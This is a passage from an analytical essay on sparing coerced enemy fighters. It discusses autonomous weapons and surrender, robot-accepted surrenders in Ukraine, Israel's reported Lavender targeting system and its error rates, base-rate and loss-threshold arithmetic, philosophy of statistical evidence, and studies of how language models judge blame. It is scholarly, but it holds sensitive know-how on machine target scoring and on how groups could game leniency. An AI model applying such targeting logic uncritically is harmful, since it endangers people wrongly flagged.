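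Sparrow considers three standards for how reliable a robot must be: as good as real soldiers, as good as soldiers who make every reasonable effort, or nearly perfect. Suppose that real soldiers miss ten surrenders in a hundred and careful ones miss four. A robot that missed seven would save three more lives than real soldiers but still fail the second standard. Sparrow doesn't choose between the standards, but the second seems the minimum anyone should accept, because an enemy owes a surrendering man the same care whether it sends a soldier or a robot.

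Sparrow then considers possible solutions. Requiring a human to approve each attack would help, but the system would no longer be autonomous and would fail when the enemy jammed the link. Radio beacons that signal surrender would not protect anyone who had lost his beacon. He thinks the most promising option is to use autonomous weapons only against targets such as tanks, ships and submarines, whose crews surrender in ways that a machine could plausibly detect.

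Much also depends on how long the weapon operates alone. A heavyweight torpedo may run for forty minutes, and if the target ship surrenders in that time, sinking it is tragic but not criminal. A weapon that searches for targets for weeks is more troubling, because no human has checked whether any particular target has surrendered. Sending one that can't recognise surrender may come close to ordering that there be no survivors, which the law forbids. Sparrow says he is undecided about this. His 2015 doubts about machine vision are now somewhat dated, but better cameras can't show whether someone raising a hand really means to surrender.

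Russian soldiers in Ukraine have begun surrendering to machines. According to the Lowy Institute, three surrendered to a remotely piloted ground vehicle near Lyman in January 2026. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian combat AI-robot takes captive three Russian soldiers* (2026) identifies the vehicle as an armed Droid TW-7.62. The Lowy Institute calls this probably the first recorded surrender to such a vehicle, but Ukrainska Pravda's *Ground robots of Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade force Russian troops to surrender* (2025) described a similar case in July 2025. Drones and explosive robots struck a Russian position, and when another robot approached, the survivors surrendered to avoid the blast. Drones then escorted them to the Ukrainian lines.

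The reported numbers grew during 2026. The Ukrainian minister Mykhailo Fedorov said that more than 100 Russians had surrendered over the winter thanks to unmanned systems. In April, according to Euromaidan Press' *No infantry*, President Zelenskyy announced that Ukraine had taken a position without infantry and that its defenders had surrendered. *Ukraine says it forced 250 Russian soldiers to surrender in daring operation* (Kottasová and Vlasova, 2026) reports Kyiv's claim that robots dropped behind enemy lines, along with armoured carriers full of explosives, helped capture more than 250 Russian troops. In June the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti likewise reported that a Russian drone had guided a stranded Ukrainian soldier to Russian positions so that he could surrender.

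The figures come from the armies, which have more reason to publicise surrenders than failed attempts. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) also warns against reading too much into the April capture, since ground robots will mostly support infantry for the foreseeable future. At Lyman, a person was steering the vehicle. That case shows that soldiers will surrender to a robot operated by a human, but it is no evidence that software can recognise a surrender by itself.

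Even so, these cases weaken one objection to capture. If a drone can lead the conscript out of his trench, nobody has to cross open ground to fetch him. An army with enough drones could then more easily meet Goodman's condition that capture must not endanger the attackers.

### Is uneven mercy unfair?

Suppose two conscripts in neighbouring trenches are equally reluctant to fight, but only one of them has a phone. The defenders intercept his call and offer him a chance to surrender, and they shell the other man. Someone might object on the second man's behalf that he died because he had no phone.

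One reply is that the rule made him no worse off, because the defenders would have shelled him anyway. Sparing neither man would be more equal but would help nobody. This seems right when the difference between the two men is luck. It is less convincing if the software handles Russian well and a minority language badly, so that it regularly misses pleas from one ethnic group. Soldiers from that group can fairly complain of discrimination even if attacking each of them is lawful. The army should improve the software or hire interpreters, and compare how often it spares members of each group, rather than spare fewer people.

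The reply fails completely when the defenders can't strike every target. If they have one shell and face two equally dangerous trenches, sparing the man with the phone means killing the man in the other trench. Evidence about one man's circumstances has then increased the danger to someone else. That choice may still be permissible, but the defenders can no longer claim that their mercy harms no enemy soldier.

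Leniency can also make the default treatment harsher. A designer who expects the system to reduce penalties for coerced people may set the standard penalty higher, and operators may come to assume that anyone without evidence of coercion is a willing member. To avoid this, an army or a platform would have to set the maximum penalty as if no reductions existed, and draw no conclusion from a lack of evidence of coercion.

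### Who bears the risk

Restraint can also lead to deaths on the side that shows it. Suppose that waiting for a robot to reach the trench gives the conscript a 60 per cent chance of surviving, but adds a 2 per cent chance that he kills a defender first. Over 500 such cases, waiting would save about 300 conscripts, and about ten defenders would die. Someone who counted all lives equally would wait. Under the ICRC's guidance, soldiers would not have to, since they needn't take additional risks to capture an armed enemy.

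The ten defenders may be conscripts too. Blum thinks that respecting soldiers' lives might require an army to accept some added risk, and a volunteer could perhaps agree to that when he enlists. It is harder to ask a conscript to take that risk to spare an enemy conscript. McMahan can answer that only the defender is in the right, but that is a reason to favour the defender. Under the harm-reducing rule, an army should therefore spend money and risk machines before it asks its troops to take more risk. Beyond that, the commander, not the software, has to decide how much risk the troops will take.

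Civilians may bear the risk instead. In 2002 Israel considered capturing Salah Shehadeh, the head of Hamas's military wing in Gaza, but gave up because any attempt in central Gaza City would have led to a deadly confrontation. It dropped a one-ton bomb on his house. According to Blum and Heymann, the bomb killed Shehadeh and his aide, along with Shehadeh's wife, three of his children and eleven other civilians. A raid might also have killed bystanders. But a system that counted only the danger to its own soldiers would have favoured the bomb too easily, so a system has to count the harm each option would do to everyone nearby.

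Outside war, the people at risk are often the victims the system is supposed to protect. If a bank let payments through because it pitied the scam worker, the victims' money would go to her captors. The third part of the rule forbids this. The bank should still stop the payments, and her circumstances should affect only what it does about her, such as whether it gives her name to the police as a suspect or as a possible victim. This leniency gives criminals some reason to fake coercion, or even to use more of it, and how serious that problem is depends on how well anyone can tell real coercion from fake.

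## Whether a machine can tell who was coerced

Armies have tried to automate finding out whether someone belongs to a hostile group. There is no good public evidence that any army has tried to automate finding out why someone joined, so the case for and against doing so has to rest mostly on arithmetic and on experience with identifying members.

### Thirty-seven thousand names

The best-known attempt to identify militants by machine is Lavender, an Israeli military system. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine, relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza. They said that the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war, and that the army knew that about 10 per cent of its choices were errors. One officer reported typically spending about 20 seconds on each name before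 authorising a bombing.

*Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with the lawyer Taylor Kate Woodcock and the computer scientist Rainer Rehak, explains the reported method, positive-unlabelled learning. The developers start with a few confirmed militants and a very large number of people whose status is unconfirmed. The software identifies what the militants have in common, then scores everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how closely they resemble those militants. An officer sets a threshold, and everyone above it becomes a potential target.

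Nobody outside the army knows exactly what raises a score. Human Rights Watch (2024) points to a book describing a very similar machine, written by the head of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. His examples of suspicious features include sharing a chat group with a suspected militant and repeatedly changing phones or addresses. But people who flee bombing also change addresses, and they lose their phones or lend them to relatives.

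*‘Lavender’* (2024), reproduced in full in the AI Incident Database, describes the check that produced the 10 per cent error rate. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names and judged 90 per cent of them correct. The army then let officers adopt the lists without looking at the underlying intelligence. If the sample contained 300 names, sampling error alone could put the true error rate anywhere from about 7 to 13 per cent, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people.

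Sampling error is probably the smaller problem. A senior officer said that on days with too few targets the army attacked at a lower threshold, and the machine then flagged civil defence workers and police officers. An error rate measured at one threshold doesn't hold at a lower one. Staff also checked the sample for affiliation with Hamas, which governed Gaza as well as fighting from it, so they might well have counted a clerk who registered births for Hamas as a correct identification. Another source said the developers had trained Lavender partly on data about employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants.

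If only 3,700 of the 37,000 names were wrong, the software wrongly flagged fewer than 2 in every 1,000 of Gaza's other residents as militants. That would be very impressive for a system trained on phone records and social contacts. It seems at least as likely that the people who checked the sample defined Hamas membership too broadly.

The officers' own check was to confirm that the target was a man, since the army believed that the military wings had no women. This could catch a woman the software had marked by mistake, but not a man who had borrowed his brother's phone. The senior officer still defended the system, because he trusted statistics more than soldiers who had just lost friends. Heller makes much the same point about real soldiers, and it has some force, though it would have more if the army had compared the system's decisions with those of soldiers.

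### What the army denies

Israel's army, the IDF, told the Guardian that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and that the army used no AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was a terrorist. IDF (2024), a longer account that the army last updated in October 2026, adds that an analyst must examine each proposed target independently, an authorised officer must approve it, and a commander must decide whether to strike. It also says that a name's presence in Lavender can't be the only basis for attacking someone.

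The army's denial that it used AI to predict who was a terrorist is hard to reconcile with a February 2023 lecture by the head of data science and AI at Unit 8200. He described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists" and said the unit had first used it in Gaza in 2021. His team ranked the results and chose a threshold. Human Rights Watch believes the tool was Lavender or another with the same underlying technology, though it could not document when or where the army used it.

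It is harder to establish how carefully people checked the output. Andersin (2025) describes the reporting as highly limited and difficult to verify in *The Use of the 'Lavender' in Gaza and the Law of Targeting*. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the London defence institute RUSI, likewise concludes that nobody can fully judge the claims unless the army opens its systems, but that the evidence suggests the army cared more about speed than accuracy.

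More testimony has since appeared in *‘NAZA’*, where Abraham and Szor (2026) describe their documentary of that name. They interviewed 24 soldiers, most of them intelligence officers, and report that in many cases the target turned out not to be in the house. The army responded that AI had never independently selected targets and that the interviewees mostly knew only the early stages of a much longer process, according to Ben Kimon (2026) in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*. The Guardian, which produced the film, replied that its investigation rests on classified documents and more than 100 sources, according to the Israeli newspaper Maariv.

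The two accounts are partly compatible, because an army can have a written procedure that requires an independent examination, and officers under pressure can reduce it to 20 seconds. There was certainly pressure. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, cites an account of a cabinet meeting two days into the war, at which the chief of staff reported 1,500 strikes and the prime minister asked why there had not been 5,000. By 10 November 2023 the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets. Ben Daniel accuses Israel of genocide, which the army's account of its procedures plainly contradicts. But readers can accept his narrower point, that a human signature means little when officers approve targets in seconds, without settling that dispute.

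Neither side describes anyone asking why a person had joined, and the law of war does not require anyone to ask. A man whom Hamas had threatened into carrying its rockets would have counted as correctly identified under either account.

### Signature strikes

The United States had already carried out signature strikes, which target people for their patterns of behavior without confirming who they are. Responsible Statecraft's *Who is responsible when an AI weapon pulls the trigger?* reports that such strikes in Pakistan and Yemen sometimes targeted men because they were of military age and lived in a particular town. It also cites a 2015 finding by the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, that signature strikes confused civilian and combatant conduct in certain cultures. Where many farmers carry rifles, for example, a rifle is poor evidence that someone is a fighter.

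Signature strikes and Lavender both rely on resemblance, but Lavender starts from records about a named person. An analyst with enough time could look him up and perhaps find that he had left the group or had never joined. A drone crew watching unidentified men load a truck has no names to look up, so it cannot learn their reasons. The pattern may even fit captives particularly well, because a man whose guards make him carry ammunition will probably be there every night, while a volunteer can take a night off.

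### Evidence of a threat

Members of a group leave traces when they call each other, meet and travel together. Coercion is often much less visible because it consists largely of what would happen if somebody refused, and if the threat works, nobody has to carry it out. A group that beats deserters in public leaves more evidence than one whose members are too frightened to desert, though the second group may be more coercive.

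An army might find evidence of coercion by intercepting a commander's threats, seeing troops posted behind a trench to stop anyone leaving, or learning that a group locks up its recruits' phones. It is harder to find out how reliable these signs are. Developers could copy the reported method behind Lavender and start with confirmed cases of coercion. But most of these would be people who had escaped, surrendered or stood trial, who may differ a good deal from those still in the group, and some would have had reasons to exaggerate. Even judges with the defendant in front of them can disagree, as Erdemović's did over whether to believe his story.

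The developers would also have to decide what counts as coercion. The conscript in the trench faced prison if he ignored the call-up, while another man might have faced a firing squad. A third might have faced prison but wanted to fight anyway. Whether the software should put all three in the same class is a moral question that the developers cannot settle by collecting more data.

### When most of the flags are wrong

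Suppose, optimistically, that developers solve these problems and find a signal with known error rates. A hostile group has 1,000 members, 300 of whom are coerced. The software flags 80 per cent of the coerced members and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the willing ones. The first row of the table shows the result, and each of the other rows changes one fact.

| Group of 1,000 | Coerced members flagged | Willing members flagged | Flags that are right |
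|---|---|---|---|
| 300 coerced | 240 | 70 | 240 of 310 (77%) |
| 50 coerced | 40 | 95 | 40 of 135 (30%) |
| 300 coerced, and half of the 700 willing members now show the signal | 240 | 350 | 240 of 590 (41%) |

The software is equally good in the first two rows. What changes is how common coercion is, which statisticians call the base rate. A company that tested its product on the first group could truthfully advertise that 77 per cent of its flags were right, and an army that used it against the second group would find that most of them were wrong. The army may have only a rough idea which group it is facing. (The error rates themselves may also differ between ethnic groups.)

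An unflagged person may still have been coerced. In the first group the software leaves 690 people unflagged, and an operator who assumed they were all volunteers would be wrong about the 60 who were coerced. Those 60 are about 9 per cent of the unflagged, well below the 30 per cent coerced in the whole group.

### How sure is sure enough?

Whether 77 per cent is enough depends on what each mistake costs. Let p be the probability that a flagged person is coerced. Let W be the loss from sparing a willing member, and C the loss from harming a coerced one. If the system is lenient, it makes a mistake only when the person is willing, so the expected loss is (1 − p) × W. If it is harsh, it makes a mistake only when he is coerced, and the expected loss is p × C. Leniency is the better choice when

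(1 − p) × W < p × C,

which rearranges to

p > W / (W + C).

If W is 3 and C is 1, the threshold is 75 per cent. Only the first group exceeds it, and only narrowly. Sparing all 310 flagged people in that group gives a loss of 70 × 3 = 210, while harming them all gives a loss of 240. In the second group, the loss would be 285 from sparing everyone flagged and only 40 from harming them.

Those values make sparing one willing member three times as bad as harming one coerced member. Someone who thought the reverse would set W at 1 and C at 3. That lowers the threshold to 25 per cent, so all three groups pass. People who agree about the evidence can therefore disagree about what to do, and an engineer should not settle that disagreement by choosing a default setting.

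The losses also depend on what the system is deciding. If the choice is between firing now and watching the trench for another hour, and no friendly troops are nearby, W may be close to zero while C is a man's life. Even weak evidence of coercion then justifies waiting. But if the soldiers in that trench are about to overrun a village, W is very large.

The formula leaves out the important fact that a coerced man can still shoot people. If D is the loss from his continuing to fight after being spared, the threshold becomes W / (W + C − D). With W at 3, C at 1 and D at 0.2, it rises to about 79 per cent, and the first group no longer passes. If D is as large as C, no evidence of coercion, however strong, can justify leniency under this formula. It therefore matters that a lenient option still stops the threat. D falls close to zero if the man accepts an offer of surrender, but not if he is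 left in the trench with his rifle.

### Faking coercion, and causing it

The third row of the table shows what could happen once a group learns which signal the software checks for. Half of the willing members now show the signal, and the share of correct flags falls from 77 to 41 per cent. With W at 3 and C at 1, the policy breaks even when 80 willing members show the signal. Since 70 do so by accident, eleven successful fakers would make the policy worse than having none. With W at 1 and C at 3, the policy would still be worth having even if all 700 willing members showed the signal, because 240 of 940 flags would be correct, just above the 25 per cent threshold.

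Designers could look for signals that are hard to fake. Anyone can complain about his commander on the phone, but a committed fighter has to stop fighting to walk away from his rifle in view of a drone. Such signals may also be hard for coerced people to send. A conscript whose officers shoot deserters can't safely walk away from his rifle, and a captive under constant guard may not be able to send any signal at all. A system that required such signals would tend to help people under moderate pressure and miss those under the most severe pressure.

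More disturbingly, leniency could lead groups to coerce more people. With 50 coerced members, the second group in the table fails the 75 per cent test and gets no leniency. If its leaders abduct 250 people and force them to serve in place of volunteers, it will have the same makeup as the first group. Its enemies would then spare 310 of its members, including 70 who are there by choice. The leaders could put the forced recruits at the front and keep the volunteers behind them.

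The strength of this incentive depends on the form leniency takes. If the enemy holds fire, every forced recruit helps protect the group's position. If the enemy tries to get forced recruits out, by offering a safe route or accepting their surrender, the group loses the people it has coerced. That is a good reason to prefer helping recruits get out, though doing so doesn't remove the problem, since a group can respond by guarding them more closely or threatening their families.

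### The comparison with human shields

Armies already face a similar problem when an enemy places civilians around its weapons. Penn CERL's *The Conference*, the programme of a University of Pennsylvania meeting on the ethics of war, notes that the law distinguishes voluntary from involuntary human shields based on agency and coercion. Lawyers disagree about how much protection voluntary shields lose. Involuntary shields keep full protection, but an attack on a nearby military target may still be lawful if the expected harm to them is not excessive.

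This protection gives a defender who doesn't care about civilians an incentive to use them as shields, especially against an attacker who does care. The IDF accuses Hamas of doing this systematically in Gaza. Additional Protocol I forbids the practice but also provides that one side's violation does not release the other from its duties to civilians. States were therefore willing to protect coerced people even though doing so gave some commanders a reason to coerce them.

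This is some precedent for sparing coerced members, but not a close one, because an involuntary shield threatens nobody, whereas a forced recruit may be firing a machine gun. Uncertainty about coercion is also easier to handle with shields. Drone footage can show how many people are on a roof, but not whether a family is there out of loyalty or because gunmen have locked the stairs. An attacker can presume that civilians are there against their will. If he presumed the same about every soldier in an army of conscripts, and held fire for that reason, he could hardly fight at all.

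### Is the score about him?

Even if nobody cheats, some philosophers would doubt that such a score is a judgment about an individual. The 77 per cent figure describes a group of 310 people who share a signal. The conscript in the trench is one of them, and he either was coerced into being there or wasn't. A system that scores him may only have moved him from a large category to a smaller one. The same doubt applies to police software that scores suspected gang members.

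Judith Jarvis Thomson, in *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986), discusses a cab that causes an accident and drives off. The court knows only that Red Cab runs 60 per cent of the cabs in town and that its competitor runs the rest. It is more likely than not that Red Cab was responsible, yet most people feel that this isn't enough to make the company pay. Thomson thinks this is because the evidence has no suitable causal connection with the accident. A witness's report of seeing a red cab would have one, since the cab's colour would help to explain the report, whereas nothing about the accident explains how many cabs the company runs.

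Her test separates two kinds of evidence about the conscript. If he tells his mother on the phone that he always fires high, his reluctance probably explains why he says so. But the army may know only that most men from his province serve under threat, which would be just as true if he had volunteered. A targeting system can easily mix the two kinds. The book by the head of Unit 8200 lists sharing a chat group with a militant as a suspicious feature, and someone may be in that group because he is a militant himself. The intelligence sources said that Lavender had sometimes marked people by mistake because they had the same name and nickname as a militant, which is not a result of being one.

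Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen argues in *We Are All Different* (2011) that all evidence about people relies on generalisations. A court believes the witness because people with good eyesight who stand close to an accident usually get the colour right, and an army believes the conscript because it assumes men rarely lie to their mothers about such things. If every judgment is statistical in this way, treating someone as an individual means at most using all the relevant information one can reasonably get, not avoiding statistics.

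Thomson can accept that witnesses make mistakes and that we know how often. She claims that their testimony is connected to the facts of the case in a way that statistical evidence isn't. But that connection may not matter to the people at risk. If two methods each kill ten innocent people in a hundred, the victims of one have no obvious reason to wish the army had used the other.

David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher give a practical reason not to convict people on bare statistics about their group in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (2012). If courts did this, a person's own conduct would hardly affect his chance of conviction, which would weaken his incentive to obey the law. The same reasoning applies to targeting. A man whose score depends on his relatives, his street and the previous owner of his phone can't lower it by refusing to join an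 armed group, so he may decide that he might as well join.

Benjamin Eidelson's account in *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015) applies especially well to coercion. He thinks that treating people as individuals means giving reasonable weight to evidence of how they have used their autonomy to shape their lives, and not treating their future choices as already fixed. On this view, a system that ignores an available recording of the conscript's call fails to treat him as an individual, because the call shows how he has used the little freedom he has. Eidelson doesn't object to statistics as such, but a system also fails to treat the conscript as an individual if it predicts he will shoot because men in his unit usually do, and gives no weight to his having fired high for months. Eidelson requires only evidence that is reasonably available, and an army that tapped every family's phone to learn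 who was reluctant would hardly be respecting the conscripts' autonomy.

Most of these objections concern using statistics against someone, and using them in his favour is easier to defend. A defendant may use statistics to raise a doubt about his guilt, though a prosecutor should not rely on them alone to convict him. Likewise, if most men from the conscript's province serve under threat, he has no complaint when the defenders therefore offer him a chance to surrender before using force. The defenders might object, however, because he could shoot them while they wait for his answer.

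## How language models assign blame to people acting under pressure

Even with conclusive evidence that a man was threatened, someone must weigh the threat against what he did to decide how much blame he deserves. Designers may well give that job to a language model. Researchers have tested how these models judge responsibility and blame, mostly with stories about accidents, quarrels and hospital patients.

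### Five facts that shape blame

Attribution theory is the branch of psychology that studies how people explain behaviour and assign blame for it. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) bases its tests on three versions of the theory. In Bernard Weiner's version, people ask whether a bad outcome came from the person or the situation, then whether the person could have controlled it, and then whether anything mitigates the person's responsibility. Kelly Shaver adds whether the person foresaw the outcome, intended it and acted voluntarily. Bertram Malle and his co-authors think the questions depend on whether the act was intentional. People examine the person's reasons for an intentional act, but for an unintentional one they ask whether the person could and should have prevented the harm.

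Yu and colleagues draw five facts from these theories. The last column applies them to the scam worker.

| Fact | Question | The scam worker |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | Did the person perform the action deliberately, whether or not she wanted the outcome? | Yes, she writes the messages on purpose |
| Voluntariness | Did she act freely, rather than under threats, orders or pressure? | No |
| Foreknowledge | Did she know what would happen, or should she have foreseen it? | Yes |
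| Controllability | Did she have the practical means to prevent the outcome? | Hardly, since her captors control the phone |
| Obligation | Did her role or situation give her a duty to prevent it? | Debatable |

The only clear differences between a captive forced to commit fraud and a willing fraudster would be voluntariness and controllability, so a model that judges these factors badly will struggle to tell the two people apart.

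Yu and colleagues also distinguish responsibility, or how far someone is answerable for an outcome, from blame, or how much moral criticism they deserve after their excuses are taken into account. In their account, coercion can lower both. McMahan uses "responsibility" more narrowly and thinks duress usually leaves a soldier liable, so a model that matched the psychologists' account perfectly would still not be measuring liability.

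### Thirty-two models and an artillery strike

In one of Yu and colleagues' scenarios, a general orders a strike during an artillery exercise and lets a platoon leader choose between two abandoned buildings. The general doesn't know that workers are cleaning one of them. The platoon leader and the soldier under him both know, but the platoon leader chooses that building anyway. The strike injures the workers. The model has to rate each man's responsibility and blame as "high", "medium", "low" or "no".

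Some of the other scenarios come from psychology research, and the rest are rewritten posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. All are in both English and Chinese. Two experts in social psychology independently answered 8,800 questions about them and agreed on 86.8 per cent. The researchers discarded the rest and gave the 7,639 agreed questions to 32 language models.

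The best model, xAI's Grok-4.3, matched the experts 58 per cent of the time, averaged over responsibility and blame. The average model matched them 43 per cent of the time on responsibility and 40 per cent on blame. Always giving the most common answer would have matched them about 41 per cent of the time on responsibility and 31 per cent on blame. These results are poor, especially since the test no longer included the questions that divided the experts, which were presumably the hardest.

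Exact matching is a harsh standard because it counts "medium" as a complete failure when the right answer is "high". Yu and colleagues therefore also checked whether models put the people in each constructed scenario in the right order, using a rank correlation that is 1 for a perfect match and around 0 for guesswork. Grok-4.3 scored 0.627 overall and 0.702 on blame alone. Models are thus better at ranking people by blame than at estimating how much blame each person deserves. But the amount is what matters if McMahan is right that soldiers should take greater risks to spare someone with a better excuse.

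Larger models agreed with the experts more often. Several of the 32 were small or cheap versions, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini, so the strongest models would probably score higher. Asking models to reason step by step raised average accuracy only from 40 to 43 per cent, and telling them to consider the five facts raised it only to 42. Yu and colleagues also wrote a simple rule that calculated the answer from the correct value of each fact. It matched 47 per cent of the blame labels, more than the average model did. The many mismatches suggest that the five facts, at least as this rule combines them, do not determine how much blame people assign.

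### Orders and constraint

Only 747 of the questions involve a chain of command, in which a superior orders a strike, a shooting or a task at a company and someone gets hurt.

| Type of scenario | Responsibility matched | Blame matched | Order of responsibility | Order of blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special relation between the people | 52% | 61% | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Supervisor and subordinate, or parent and child | 39% | 46% | 0.23 | 0.48 |
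| Chain of command | 48% | 62% | 0.32 | about 0.65 |
| Reddit posts (one person judged in each) | 67% | 60% | – | – |

Grok-4.3 was fairly good at identifying who deserved blame in a chain of command but much worse at ranking the same people by responsibility. None of the other models did noticeably better. This may be because orders divide the factors that usually make one person responsible among several people. In the artillery case, the general started everything but didn't know about the workers, while the soldier knew but was following orders. The experts also agreed with each other somewhat less often about these cases.

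The appendices break the results down by whether the person acted freely. GPT-5-mini matched 70 per cent of the responsibility labels for people who did and 59 per cent for people who didn't, and Grok-4.3 matched 67 and 57 per cent. On blame, each model's scores for the two groups differed by 3 points or less.

The two sets of questions differ in more than coercion, so the gap between them doesn't establish that coercion confuses models about responsibility. Yu and colleagues warn against attributing such gaps to any single fact. In their constructed scenarios, a person's role determines whether he acts voluntarily, so a model never sees the same soldier with and without a threat. Their definition of constraint also includes obeying a superior without any threat, which puts an employee who does what his manager tells him in the same class as a captive.

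### Looking inside the models

A model can give the right answer for the wrong reasons, so Yu and colleagues also examined the internal states of five small models, with between 1 and 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). As a model processes a story, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. The researchers recorded this list, z, just before the model gave its judgment. They then trained a simple classifier, or probe, to estimate from it the probability p that the person had acted voluntarily:

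p = σ(w · z + b)

Here w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and σ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. Each of the five facts had its own probe at each layer. For the constructed scenarios, the researchers tested the probes on types of story that they had not used in training. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. The probes for intention and obligation were right close to 90 per cent of the time in three of the models, while the results for voluntariness varied more between models.

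A probe can find information that the model never uses. To check for this, Yu and colleagues added αv to the hidden state z or subtracted it. Here v is the direction the probe associates with acting freely, with its overlap with the other four facts removed, and α is the size of the change. If models treat voluntariness as people do, adding αv should increase blame and subtracting it should reduce blame. A change passed the test only if it shifted significantly more than half of the judgments as expected. It also had to significantly outperform both a random change of the same size and a change from a probe trained on scrambled labels.

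Intention and obligation passed in all five models, for judgments of both responsibility and blame, at the layers 60 and 80 per cent of the way through the model. Voluntariness also passed in every model, but only at certain middle layers, and the results varied by model and judgment.

Yu and colleagues do not explain why voluntariness had less consistent effects. It may be because the label combines orders, social pressure and threats, which a model may represent in different ways. This seems likelier than a shortage of data, because although voluntariness had fewer labelled examples than intention (4,112 against 7,639), obligation had only 5,153 and did well. Roles fixed voluntariness in the constructed scenarios, but they fixed obligation too, so that can't be the whole reason. A failed test does not show that a model ignores coercion, and results from such small models may not hold for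 larger ones.

### Judging a patient responsible, then choosing at random

A system also has to decide how to act on its judgment. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) gave language models stories about two patients who need the same kidney. The patients are alike except that one drinks heavily, takes drugs, smokes or eats badly. They tested 12 models, seven of them with extended reasoning both on and off, for a total of 19 configurations, and compared the answers with those of people in an earlier study.

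On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the second patient's responsibility for his own behaviour at 4.42, and the models rated it at 4.43. But the models held him slightly less responsible than people did for his kidney failure (3.76 versus 3.94) and for losing the transplant (3.37 versus 3.56), although models with reasoning switched on matched people on both.

In a second set of stories, one patient had given up the habit and both patients had the same prospects. About 68 per cent of people still gave the kidney to the one who had never had the habit. The models chose to allocate the kidney at random in about 83 per cent of trials. They also rated a decision based on behaviour as more unfair than people did, at 5.6 out of 7 compared with 3.9.

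Switching on reasoning widened this gap. It raised the models' ratings of the patient's responsibility for his illness by 0.36 points and for losing the transplant by 0.56 points. It also raised the share of random choices from 81.5 to 88 per cent, though two model families account for most of that rise. Hosseini and colleagues then examined written reasoning from five models. In 97 per cent of the cases where a model had rated the patient highly responsible and still chosen at random, its reasoning acknowledged his responsibility and appealed to fairness. They sorted these texts mainly by keyword, which is a crude method, but the models' reasoning does not seem to have simply omitted their earlier judgment.

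The models were less reluctant when each question came in a separate conversation, with random choices falling to 64 per cent. They still gave some weight to blame, favouring the other patient in 24 per cent of trials if the smoker or drinker had known the risk, but in only 7.5 per cent if he had had no easy way to find out.

What the patient knew also affected the models' ratings much more than people's, which barely changed. The models' rating of his responsibility for his behaviour fell from 6.4 to 3.9 out of 7 when he could not easily have known the risk, and they were about as lenient when someone had misinformed him. If the same holds in war, a language model might excuse a soldier who believed his government's propaganda more readily than most people would.

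### From patients to enemies

A language model might recognise that the conscript acted under threat and still recommend the same strike, but the medical results are weak evidence that it would. Nobody forced the patient to smoke, so the experiment didn't test coercion. The patient has harmed himself and threatens nobody, whereas the conscript may shoot someone tomorrow. Tossing a coin also has no sensible equivalent for a drone operator with one man on the screen. Models have presumably learned medicine's strong norm of treating patients equally from their training data, and it is unclear whether they would apply it to an enemy.

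The results are also consistent with two different principles. One is that nobody should be worse off because he is to blame, and the other is that blame should have no effect at all. Both support a random choice between the patients, but they have different implications in the trench. A model following the first principle could still offer the coerced conscript a chance to surrender, as the harm-reducing rule recommends, whereas a model following the second would treat him exactly like the enthusiast beside him, which amounts to judging by category.

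The setting could also affect how models assign blame. Hosseini and colleagues asked the models to answer as participants in a study, while an army's AI agent would follow its operator's instructions. They also note that they did not test a legal framing, in which responsibility normally has consequences.

### Irrelevant details, and relevant ones

Real case files contain many details that don't bear on blame. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) collected 60 emotional but morally irrelevant short texts and pictures, such as a description of a pleasant picnic or a foul smell, and placed them before moral questions. Unpleasant texts generally made the models less likely to choose the action that followed common moral rules, and most of the models became more likely to condemn other people.

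Unpleasant text had the largest effect on Llama-3.2-3B, a small model whose probability of choosing the right action in easy cases fell by more than 30 percentage points. But this model did worse after any added text, even pleasant text. Compared with neutral text, unpleasant text did not lower any model's probability of choosing the right action by much more than 10 points. When models judged other people's everyday actions, Qwen3-4B became over 20 points more likely to call them wrong, while GPT-4.1 showed no significant change. Reasoning reduced the effect but did not remove it, and telling models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help.

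A moderation system could have this problem if it reviewed the clerk's burial notices in the same prompt as another member's execution videos. Shaw and colleagues suggest separating fact-gathering from the decision and cutting the prompt down to the core facts. That seems sensible, but whoever cuts the prompt must recognise which facts are core. They could easily remove a sentence about what happened to the last clerk who refused, thinking it was background.

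Models may also respond differently from people to details that ought to matter. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, took 302 dilemmas, such as whether to kill a gang's leader to save hostages, and rewrote them to stress the good consequences of breaking a rule, the suffering it would relieve, or a family tie to the people affected. Nearly all of the 22 models tested became more willing to break the rule, usually by 5 to 15 percentage points. Family ties had the largest effect on the 132 people surveyed, while most models responded most to consequences.

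A model that agreed with people about the plain version of a dilemma did not necessarily shift as they did when the details changed. An army could therefore see a model respond sensibly to a bare description of the conscript and still not know how it will respond when the file describes the frightened villagers behind the trench. Sauter and Schirmer could also increase or decrease this sensitivity in one small model by editing its hidden states, though this modestly reduced its general abilities. If that works in larger models, developers could adjust how much a person's plight affects the recommendation, and an army might prefer to reduce that effect.

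### The missing experiment

These studies give some reason to trust a good language model to rank a few people roughly by blame. They give much less reason to trust its estimate of how far a threat excuses a particular conscript, because none of them varies only the threat. They also do not show whether a model would act on its judgment when the person is an enemy.

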